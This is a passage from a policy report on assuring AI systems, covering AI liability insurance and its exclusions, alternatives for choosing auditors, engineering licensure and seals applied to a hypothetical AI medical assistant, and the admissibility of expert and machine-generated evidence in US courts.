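That last argument goes too far. Officials need less expertise to order a second assessment or investigate after an incident than to verify every model themselves. Weil's plan also keeps public oversight for the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect, and those are the hardest to judge. But Gujarat's regulator could already revoke auditors' certification, and nearly a third of the readings were still false. The threat of losing a licence is unlikely to work unless somebody regularly repeats the verifier's tests.

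### What insurers sell and what they exclude

The AI cover on sale in 2025 and 2026 is much more modest than Weil's proposal. The product closest to vouching is from Munich Re, a German reinsurer that has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. An AI company promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers the cost if the model falls short. The medical assistant's maker could back its advertised rate this way, but the policy would need the same precise definition of harm that an audit would.

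Armilla sells AI liability cover on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to AI Productivity's *Insurers Draw Battle Lines on AI*, Armilla's policy pays up to $25 million per organisation and covers hallucinations, leaked data and models whose performance drifts. AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with its AIUC-1 standard, so its underwriters can use the standard's quarterly test results. This arrangement is close to a small-scale version of Weil's model, though AIUC has an interest in selling both the standard and the cover.

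In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, lists what can trigger payment, including an agent that:

- exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval
- exposes data without permission
- produces inaccurate or unsafe outputs
- discriminates, or behaves badly because someone has manipulated it.

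The policy covers the business's own losses and claims by others. A newer start-up, Harbor, plans to go further by monitoring every agent a company runs and blocking bad actions, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It would then insure the remaining risk with its own money.

Many other insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. Since January 2026 they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard clauses written by the insurance-data company Verisk. One clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) counted at least six large insurers that had filed their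 own exclusions with state regulators by April.

It is unclear how many policies will contain these clauses. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, includes a prediction that 95 percent of insurers would adopt them immediately. But a Verisk vice president who helped write the clauses did not know how many insurers were using them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026). No leading court case had yet shown how judges would interpret them.

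The exclusions could leave auditors uninsured too. Dubose and Van Houten (2026) quote one in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. If the medical assistant's auditor had such a clause in its professional policy and had used a language model as the faulty grader, the insurer could refuse to pay. A hospital that successfully sued the auditor might then collect very little.

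The exclusions matter for Weil's proposal because they show that insurers with money at stake may refuse to cover a risk they don't understand. A law requiring developers to buy insurance does not ensure that anyone will sell it to them. Armilla's $25 million limit is 2.5 percent of the $1 billion in damage that can count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. If no insurer offered enough cover, the government would have to provide it, lower the requirement or stop the developer from operating.

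### Pooled fees, assigned auditors and public evaluators

Other arrangements would change who chooses or pays the auditor without involving an insurer:

| Option | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What could still bias the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The developer | All developers, through a levy | Wanting the developer to choose it again |
| Assignment | A regulator | The developer, at a fixed fee | Wanting to please the regulator |
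| Customers' pool | A group of hospitals | The hospitals | Relying on the developer for access |
| Public evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | Political pressure to help the country's AI industry |

Pooled fees are affordable. A levy of 0.1 percent on a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the Illinois threshold, would raise $500,000, within the range that Brundage and colleagues guess a basic audit would cost. But Duflo and colleagues point out that central payment alone would have left plants free to shop for a friendly auditor. A pooled system therefore also needs to assign auditors, and a regulator that did this for AI would have to match the auditors' skills to the risk.

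US lawmakers came close to trying this with credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with a study, and issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

Customers have the strongest interest in an accurate audit. Fifteen hospitals could split a $400,000 audit of the medical assistant for about $27,000 each and make the auditor answerable to them by contract. But other hospitals could wait and read the result for free, and if enough did, nobody would commission the audit. The maker would also have to give the auditor access to the system, which the hospitals could make a condition of buying.

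A public evaluator has no client to lose. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than the non-profit evaluators. Its access to models still depends largely on voluntary agreements with developers.

A public evaluator may also be immune from lawsuits over careless mistakes. US law generally bars claims against the federal government for negligent misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple paid too much for a house after a federal housing agency carelessly inspected and overvalued it, and the Supreme Court held they could not recover the difference. A hospital that bought the medical assistant because of a federal evaluator's careless report would probably lose its lawsuit for the same reason.

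## Could a licensed engineer sign off on an AI system?

Audit firms, insurers and government agencies vouch for things as organisations, but in the United States an individual usually has to vouch for the design of a bridge or hospital building too. A professional engineer (PE), licensed by a state after a degree, two exams and about four years of experience, signs the drawings and stamps them with a personal seal. If the medical assistant needed a similar seal, the hospital would at least know the name of one qualified person who had put their career at risk by approving it.

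### What an engineer asserts by sealing a document

Under the New York State Education Department's *Guidelines for Professional Engineering Practice in New York State*, an engineer who seals a document takes professional responsibility for the work. The engineer declares that, to the best of their knowledge and ability, the work is accurate, meets the applicable codes and follows normal standards of practice.

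An engineer's seal does not guarantee that the building will stand. The National Society of Professional Engineers' guide *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023) defines the standard of care as the care and skill that engineers ordinarily use in similar circumstances. An engineer who met that standard has generally not been negligent, even if the design fails. The seal also covers only the work that the document clearly identifies, so several engineers can seal one set of drawings if each marks their own part.

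Engineers may seal only work that was under their "responsible charge", meaning their direct control and personal supervision. According to NSPE, they must take part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who do, so reading the finished drawings is not enough. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to have and use the authority to change or reject work in progress. NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* reports that engineers in North Carolina may now have responsible charge over subcontractors as well as their own employees.

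An engineer who seals bad work can lose their licence. In July 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people, after an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, recounts that the engineer argued each engineer was responsible for their own part of the work. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee instead held the engineer who sealed the final design responsible for every part of the structure. Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers involved.

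Engineers can also be sued, and NSPE warns that a firm's general liability insurance usually doesn't cover sealed work. Prosecutions are rarer because they generally require more than ordinary carelessness. In 2012, part of the roof of a shopping centre in Elliot Lake, Ontario, collapsed and killed two women. Robert Wood had inspected the building weeks earlier and reported it sound. Prosecutors charged him with criminal negligence, but a judge acquitted him in 2017.

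### The exemption for manufacturers

The medical assistant's maker probably doesn't need to employ a licensed engineer. Most states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer from licensing, under the "industrial exemption". *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* counted fourteen states without this exemption. A survey of state laws posted on the American Society of Civil Engineers' forum, *unlicensed engineers working for licensure exemption organizations*, concludes that most states don't require a licensed engineer to be in charge of designing aeroplanes or cars.

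States mainly require licences for people who offer engineering services directly to the public or submit designs to an agency for approval. Civil engineers often do both, and about 40 percent of them had licences in 2001, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants states to phase out licensing exemptions for anyone in charge of engineering that could affect public safety.

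### The attempt to license software engineers

In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Its licensing board expected licensing to improve both education and practice, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, a paper in Communications of the ACM whose authors were sceptical. The board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society to help design an exam.

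In May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers, saying it was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable, according to Communications of the ACM. In June 2000 the ACM left the committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

The council's main objection was that nobody knew how to test whether a person could write safe software. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, says, "We do not have building codes for programs." The public would take a licence as proof that the holder could produce dependable software, and the council thought the field was too immature for anyone to guarantee that.

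An ACM task force on safety-critical software reached the same conclusion. Its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, set out the reasons in Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*:

- Candidates would have to pass a general engineering exam that covered subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, leaving less time to study software.
- The exams were multiple-choice, which suits questions with one right answer but not judgements about whether a system is safe.
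- Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, by which time much of the software material would be out of date.
- Almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would be exempt.

Knight and Leveson also worried about lawsuits. Courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because their profession was not licensed. With licensing, juries and insurers might decide what counted as good practice.

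Supporters replied that licensing helps a field mature. Some members of the ACM's own advisory panel had hoped for this, and others thought licensing was inevitable and that the ACM should help shape it.

A national exam followed in 2013. NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies developed it with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing exams for the state boards. By early 2018, NCEES had given the exam five times, to 81 candidates in total. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 first-time candidates took it in April 2017, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam. NCEES ended the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

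NCEES's director of exam services pointed out that few software graduates were taking the general exam that came before the software one, and that people had little reason to sit an exam when state boards weren't regulating the profession. The low numbers therefore don't show that the software exam was a bad test of competence. A software engineer can still get a licence through the computer engineering exam, which IEEE-USA recommends to those who are ready for the general exam. But few AI engineers are likely to seek a voluntary licence unless a law or a large customer requires it.

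### Proposals to license AI engineers

NSPE now argues that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as a professional engineer. That would plausibly include the developers of the medical assistant, and perhaps the hospital staff who run it. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and status from such a rule, though it has long made the same argument about other industries.

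NCEES has been more cautious. In its *Licensure Exchange* (2026), NCEES president Elizabeth Beckett suggests that a licensing system designed today would have to consider fields that now fall outside it. She adds that this means only asking where the public is at risk, not licensing everything.

Sharma proposes a federal board to license engineers who build commercial AI products, with an exemption for academic research. The board, which would include members of the public, would define the profession's scope and set technical and ethical standards with professional associations. Engineers who broke those standards could face malpractice suits or lose their licences. Whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all of it, from the selection of training data to the attempts to break the finished system.

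Sharma's best example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use, often because of basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them. A licensing board could plausibly have punished such errors, because other engineers could recognise them as errors.

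Sharma and the ACM draw opposite conclusions from the field's immaturity. The ACM feared that a licence would give the public false confidence until engineers had agreed on standards. Sharma thinks that engineers will agree on standards only if a profession forces them to, and notes that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. But doctors can usually point to trials of the drug they prescribe, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. Sharma's example of a good professional standard, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, took thousands of experts six years. A code for AI would have to focus on testing methods, which go out of date more slowly than models do.

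Malpractice law might also protect the hospital less than Sharma's proposal suggests. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can decide that a whole industry's normal practice is careless, but in a malpractice case, according to Sharma, the court has to respect professional custom. Suppose most AI engineers relied on automated graders without having physicians check them. An engineer who sealed the assistant's harm rate using a grader that missed nine out of ten harmful answers could then argue that relying on an unchecked grader was normal practice.

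Another objection is that professions protect their own members. Sharma concedes that medical boards are short of money and staff and often too lenient, and that doctors have used licensing rules to keep out competitors. Sharma proposes a well-funded board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, and outside enforcement by an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier sees the appeal of licensing but doubts that it is feasible.

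### What the signer must check personally

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has considered for decades when engineers may seal work done by other people or by software. Its opinions are advisory, but they are the clearest account of what a signer has to do.

A 1986 case involved the chief engineer of a large firm, who sealed plans that employees had drawn up. The engineer helped set the design requirements, answered technical questions and trusted the staff, but had too many projects to check each design in detail. The board found this unethical, according to a later NSPE ruling. In 2016, the board considered a case in which a sprinkler contractor had asked a fire-protection engineer to review and seal a finished layout. It advised the engineer to refuse and offer instead to begin the design process properly.

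New York is more flexible. An engineer there may seal certain plans that others prepared, such as a fast-food chain's standard restaurant design, after writing a thorough evaluation and adapting the plans to the site. The engineer must keep the evaluation for at least six years and may be treated as having prepared everything personally. An engineer who reviewed only part of the work should say so on the sealed documents.

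The board has applied the same principles to software. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal drawings produced with computer-aided design tools, if the work was under their direction and control. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) describes a case in which an environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and plans for changing a site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report carefully against journal articles but only skimmed the plans. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

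The board accepted the engineer's review of the report but objected that the engineer had uploaded the client's private data without permission and left out citations. It found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans. It wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the tool's suggestions and understand the result before accepting it, much as with an intern's work.

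Licensing boards have taken a similar position:

- In July 2025 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, told engineers who use AI to keep responsible charge of all aspects of the work.
- NCEES adopted a position on responsible use the following month, according to NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025).
- Idaho's board sent that position to its engineers in January 2026 but has not made it law, as the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) explains.

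In Europe, Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) warns that using AI does not transfer liability away from the engineer.

All of this guidance is about engineers who use AI to design something else. They can check what the AI produced before they seal it. An engineer who sealed the medical assistant would be signing before it had written any of next year's million answers. The engineer could check only the system and a sample of its past answers, so the seal would depend on how well that sample predicts the future ones.

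### Could anyone take responsible charge of the medical assistant?

A structural engineer who seals the design of a hospital building certifies that it meets a code, which sets the loads its floors must carry. No such code exists for an AI medical assistant. Naser (2025) found in *The Engineer's Dilemma* that engineering codes lack explicit rules even for engineers who use machine learning to design buildings.

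Naser suggests a possible way around this. Some building codes are performance-based, meaning they set a required result and let the engineer use any sound method to show that the design achieves it. Fire engineers working under such codes use computer simulations to justify their designs. The hospital and the maker could likewise agree on a maximum harm rate, a definition of serious harm and a test method, and an engineer could certify that the assistant had passed. But the engineer would not be certifying that the agreed rate was safe enough. For buildings, public officials make that decision when they adopt a code.

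Responsible charge is a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant runs on a language model that several hundred people at another company trained. An engineer at the assistant's maker had no power to change or reject their work while it was in progress, and may not be allowed to see how they did it.

Large engineering projects can divide this responsibility. NSPE's code of ethics lets one engineer coordinate and seal a whole project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment seal it. The company that trained the model could have one engineer seal the data collection, another the training software and a third the safety tests. But the assistant's advice about chest pain comes from all of these segments together rather than any one of them, and nobody designed it.

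A structural engineer specifies a standard grade of steel without supervising the mill, which certifies that samples from the batch reached the required strength. The engineer can then calculate how a beam of that grade will behave in a new building. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because a good score on a medical exam can't be used to calculate how often the model will mislead a frightened patient.

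An engineer at the company could take responsible charge of the parts it builds around the model. These include the filters, the standing instructions, the rule that sends emergencies to a nurse, and the tests a new version must pass before release. The engineer could also refuse to release a version that fails those tests, if the company gave them the authority.

### Boeing's 737 MAX and the power to refuse

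Sharma argues that a licence would give engineers at AI companies grounds to refuse an unsafe instruction, just as a hospital can't make a doctor see so many patients that the care becomes malpractice. According to training material from NCDOT, North Carolina's transportation department, engineers must already notify their employer and the authorities if their judgement is overruled in a way that endangers the public.

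But a refusal stops a release only if the company needs the signature and cannot easily get it from someone else. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows the risk of relying on signers who work for the maker. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some approvals to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees, called authorised representatives, acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, it also chose them, and they reported to its managers.

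The MAX had new flight software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the authorised representatives knew about the simulator result but did not report it to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

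Delegation was only one cause of the crashes, and the FAA made mistakes of its own. Flying had also become very safe over decades when company employees, who knew the aircraft better than outsiders, did much of the certifying. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company representative, and made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with the representatives' work.

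Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, the pilot Mark Forkner, with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The case shows how hard it can be to convict an individual for what a large company failed to disclose, although it did not involve an engineer's seal.

An engineer at the medical assistant's maker would have less support than Boeing's representatives had, because the engineer would not be acting for a regulator. For a refusal to be effective, a law would have to forbid the company from releasing the assistant without an engineer's seal, protect the engineer from dismissal, and require the company to show a written refusal to the next engineer it asked.

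### What an engineer could honestly seal

An engineer with authority over releases could still seal some useful statements about the assistant, even without a new licensing law:

| Statement | Could an engineer seal it? | What the engineer would need to have done |
|---|---|---|
| "In version 4.1, any message that mentions chest pain goes to a nurse within one minute." | Yes, if tests support it | Directed the design of the rule and tested it with many different wordings, including misspellings |
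| "The model, filters and instructions at the twelve hospitals match the configuration we tested." | Yes | Controlled the release and compared the installed versions with the tested one |
| "We drew 300,000 conversations at random, and physicians judged none of them seriously harmful." | Yes, for the sampling and the count | Supervised the sampling and the records; the physicians would sign for their own judgements |
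| "The assistant gives safe medical advice." | No | No code defines "safe", and medical advice is outside an engineer's competence |
| "The underlying model has no dangerous abilities." | No | Supervised its development, and had a test that could prove an ability absent |

The first statement may be the most valuable to the hospital. It covers a part of the system that someone specified in advance, so a test can show whether that part works as intended. The engineer could also keep the promise simple by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, detect the phrase. The rule would still miss a patient who describes "an elephant sitting on me", so the sealed document should list the wordings the engineer tested.

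A seal would also slow updates. NSPE advises that changes to sealed work go back to the engineer who sealed it, and that a revised version get its own seal where the change warrants one. If the maker rewrote the assistant's instructions every week, it would have to pay an engineer to retest the chest-pain rule each time, or combine the changes into a few larger releases a year.

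## What can an expert witness say under oath about a model?

An engineer would seal the medical assistant before patients used it, but an expert witness usually gets involved after something has gone wrong. Suppose hospitals sue the assistant's maker for breach of warranty because they believe the advertised harm rate was false. The maker calls a statistician, who testifies under oath that version 4.1 gave seriously harmful advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations.

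Sometimes a party instead offers a model's own output as evidence. A patient suing a doctor might give the assistant the medical records and show the jury its conclusion that the doctor missed a heart attack. Unless the patient also calls an expert, the doctor's lawyers have nobody to question about how the assistant reached that conclusion, whereas the hospitals' lawyers can ask the statistician how the test worked.

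### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the party calling a qualified expert to show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the expert used reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

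An amendment in December 2023 added the words "more likely than not" to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 because many judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's data and methods to the jury. It also reworded the rule's last requirement so that judges would exclude opinions stronger than the method can support. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts changes for the federal committee on evidence rules, describes the reform in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024).

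Courts often judge whether a method is reliable using five factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). None is decisive. Some state courts still use the older *Frye* test, which requires that experts in the field generally accept the method.

Suppose the statistician drew 300,000 conversations at random from the logs of the twelve hospitals using version 4.1. An automated grader screened them all. Physicians read the ones it flagged and judged none seriously harmful.

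| Daubert factor | The statistician's argument | The hospitals' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Another team can draw a new sample and repeat the count | Only if the maker provides the logs and the grader |
| Peer review and publication | Statisticians have published on random sampling for a century | No journal has reviewed this grader |
| Known or potential error rate | A standard formula gives the uncertainty from sampling | The formula ignores harmful answers that the grader missed |
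| Standards and controls | The team fixed its definition of harm before it began | The maker chose the definition |
| General acceptance | AI researchers routinely use automated graders | That doesn't show this one can recognise dangerous medical advice |

The testimony is weakest on the error rate of the method used to measure harmful advice. Courts applying *Daubert* consider that rate, which is different from the assistant's rate of harmful advice. If the true rate of harm is 5 in 100,000, the sample should contain about 15 seriously harmful conversations. A grader that misses nine out of ten would have about a 22 percent chance of flagging none of them. The statistician could answer this objection by having physicians read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, and by testing the grader on several hundred answers already known to be harmful.

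The hospitals could also argue that the sample doesn't match their claim. According to the official notes to Rule 702, a judge may exclude an opinion if there is too great a gap between the data and the conclusion. A sample from January to June is weak evidence about a hospital that received version 4.2 in July. Another factor in the notes is whether the expert did the research independently of the lawsuit. A researcher who had published a study of the assistant before anyone sued would be more convincing than one who began studying it at the request of the maker's lawyers.

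Even so, the judge might well admit the statistician's testimony. Under the notes to the 2000 version of the rule, exclusion is the exception, and a party has to show that its expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. The hospitals' expert could use a different grader and testify to a rate of 5 in 100,000, and the jury could hear both experts. The court would not be endorsing the maker's figure by admitting the statistician's testimony.

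The judge could still limit how the statistician states the conclusion. Capra reviewed reported federal criminal cases and found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of them. The committee rejected an explicit ban on overstatement, partly because members feared that lawyers would argue over every word. Instead, in a note to the 2023 amendment, it warned forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their method is subjective. By the same reasoning, the statistician could say that physicians found no serious harm in the conversations the grader flagged, but not that the assistant is safe.

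### Experts on Llama and Claude

Courts have already used expert evidence about how often generative models behave in a particular way, mainly in copyright cases. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, and one issue was whether Llama would reproduce the text. Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out memorised passages and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert agreed that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

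The federal judge relied on this evidence in June 2025 when ruling for Meta without a trial. Meta lets people download Llama, so an opposing expert can run the same model. The hospitals' expert could run the medical assistant only if the maker agreed or the court ordered it.

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* involved a question closer to the assistant's harm rate: how often Anthropic's chatbot Claude reproduced song lyrics. Music publishers wanted records of users' conversations to find out, and the two sides disagreed about how many they needed to measure something so rare. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, gave a written declaration on the sample size.

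One of the declaration's citations had the wrong title and authors because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format it. In May 2025 the judge struck the paragraph containing the citation and said the mistake hurt the credibility of the whole declaration. The judge kept the rest and ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of 5 million prompt-answer pairs. The ruling settled only what Anthropic had to produce, but it shows a court can deal with the statistics of rare outputs and can order a developer to provide the data.

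### Disclosure, exclusion and perjury

Before a federal civil trial, a hired expert must normally provide a written report. It must give every opinion and the reasons for it, the data the expert considered, the fee, and the cases in which the expert has testified in the past four years. The hospitals' lawyers could use the report to ask the statistician, in front of the jury, why nobody had checked the grader and how much the maker had paid.

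Disclosure can also reveal how an expert reached a conclusion. In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Homeowners sued 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. Koebler (2026) reports in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that an expert hired by 3M used ChatGPT to write significant parts of a report on the company's standard of care. In prompts that came out in the case, the expert asked for an "exceptional" report defending 3M and told ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault".

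The prompts suggest that the expert chose the conclusion before doing the analysis, though they don't prove that 3M was at fault. A similar request from a lawyer might have stayed secret in federal court, where the rules protect most communications between a party's lawyers and its expert. So under the disclosure rules, an expert who takes instructions from a client may be easier to expose if the expert passes those instructions on to a chatbot.

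An expert who uses AI must also be able to explain what it did. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, a damages expert had checked some calculations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot but couldn't remember the prompt. The judge entered a similar question on three court computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. According to material collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), the court found no evidence that experts generally accept AI-generated evidence. The statistician could avoid being unable to explain the grader's work by saving its version, its instructions and every score it gave.

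A judge can exclude an expert whose testimony has serious faults. In January 2025 a federal judge threw out a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, in a case about Minnesota's law on deepfakes. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting the declaration, which cited two articles that did not exist. The judge also refused to let the state file a corrected version. A party can lose its case when its expert is excluded, and opposing lawyers can bring up the exclusion whenever the expert testifies again.

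Perjury carries up to five years in prison under federal law, but prosecutors must prove that the witness did not believe the testimony. A statistician who trusted a bad grader would not be guilty of perjury. Experts are at greater risk of a perjury charge when they testify about their own work. In 2004 prosecutors charged Larry Stewart, a Secret Service ink expert, with lying about his part in the tests he described at the trial of the businesswoman Martha Stewart, but a jury acquitted him.

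### Can anyone sue the expert?

US law generally protects witnesses from lawsuits over what they say in court. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), the Supreme Court held that people convicted at trial could not use federal civil-rights law to sue police officers for damages over their testimony, even if the officers had lied. Courts worry that witnesses who fear lawsuits will refuse to testify or distort their testimony.

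States disagree about whether this protection covers an expert sued by their own client. In 1989, Washington's Supreme Court protected an engineer whose estimate of repair costs was about half the real figure. Ten years later, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let a company sue the firm that had supplied its expert on lost profits over a mathematical error that had led the judge to throw out the expert's testimony. It said clients still could not sue merely because they disliked the substance of an opinion.

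The UK went further in *Jones v. Kaney* (2011). A car had hit Jones on his motorcycle, and his lawyers hired a psychologist, Sue Kaney, who at first diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. She and the other side's expert then signed a joint statement that Jones did not have the disorder and had been deceitful. Jones alleged that Kaney had signed carelessly and that the statement forced him to settle for much less. The UK Supreme Court voted five to two to end expert witnesses' immunity from negligence claims by their own clients. The majority noted that barristers had lost a similar immunity about a decade earlier and had not become less willing to put their duty to the court first.

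If the maker's statistician made an arithmetic error, the maker could therefore sue the statistician in the UK and perhaps in Pennsylvania. The hospitals could not sue the statistician in either place. Being liable only to the client gives an expert a good reason to check the arithmetic, but it may also discourage the expert from conceding a point that hurts the client. An auditor, by contrast, can sometimes owe damages to a hospital that relied on its opinion.

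### DNA software and State v. Pickett

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in software that interprets DNA. When several people have touched a gun, a laboratory may be unable to separate their DNA by eye. Programs such as TrueAllele estimate how much more likely the laboratory's results would be if a suspect's DNA were in the mixture than if it were not. The prosecution's expert presents that number to the jury but may never have seen the program's code.

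In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask found after a fatal shooting. The defence wanted to inspect the source code before the judge decided whether the method was reliable. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, said the code was a trade secret and that published validation studies were enough. It offered an inspection on its own terms, including a $1 million liability if secrets leaked. It also said that reading the 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

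The appeal court ordered the company to give the defence access, under a protective order to keep the code secret. It reasoned that a program can implement sound science badly, and that the defence could not test this without independent access. In an earlier example, a federal judge ordered the release of the code for the New York City crime laboratory's own DNA program, and a defence reviewer then found that the program dropped data from some calculations without alerting users.

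Other judges have accepted test results. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeal court admitted evidence from a rival program, STRmix, relying partly on a study in which the program wrongly identified people who were not in a mixture about 1 percent of the time. Laboratories can measure this by mixing the DNA of known people and checking whether the program identifies them. The medical assistant's answers can be checked only against what physicians agree was harmful, so its error rate will always be harder to establish.

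The *Pickett* order would be less useful for a trained model. Programmers wrote TrueAllele's instructions line by line, so a reviewer can look for a faulty one. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read a harm rate from them. The hospitals' expert would learn more from being able to repeat and extend the maker's test, which would require:

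- version 4.1 itself, with the same instructions, filters and reference sources, and permission to run it as often as necessary
- the logs from which the statistician drew the sample, with patients' names removed
- the grader, its instructions and its scores, along with the physicians' judgements
- records of every test the maker ran on that version, including unpublished ones.

A court could require most of this under the same kind of protective order. That would be harder if another company had trained the underlying model and since retired it. The maker might also argue that its test records are legally privileged, as Workday successfully did with its bias tests. If the hospitals' expert can't run the model, they can still challenge the statistician's method but can't offer a competing measurement.

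### Proposed Rule 707

If an expert relies on an AI system, Rule 702 already requires the expert to show that the system is reliable. The rule does not clearly apply when AI output reaches the jury without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial-recognition results presented by a witness who ran the program but cannot explain it.

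The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to address this. If a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, and the evidence would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, it would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee's example was an AI diagnostic report, much like the patient's printout, offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

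The retired lawyer Thomas Allman called the rule premature at a hearing on 15 January 2026 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2026). He had found almost no cases of anyone trying to offer such evidence, and thought a party who did so without an expert would be "a fool" because cross-examination would discredit it. Capra replied that police officers were already introducing facial-recognition results in criminal cases, and that this seemed to be working.

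Allman also thought that the rule was too broad and should focus on AI output that nobody can explain. Other critics agreed that it was too broad, because "machine-generated" could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, but the AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, objected that the category was unclear and that a Google Maps result is very different from a thermometer reading. The Washington Legal Foundation worried instead that the text would let in more unreliable evidence (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The rule's supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers.

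On 7 May the committee decided not to advance the rule but prepared a new draft. According to Furman, who chairs the committee, the draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

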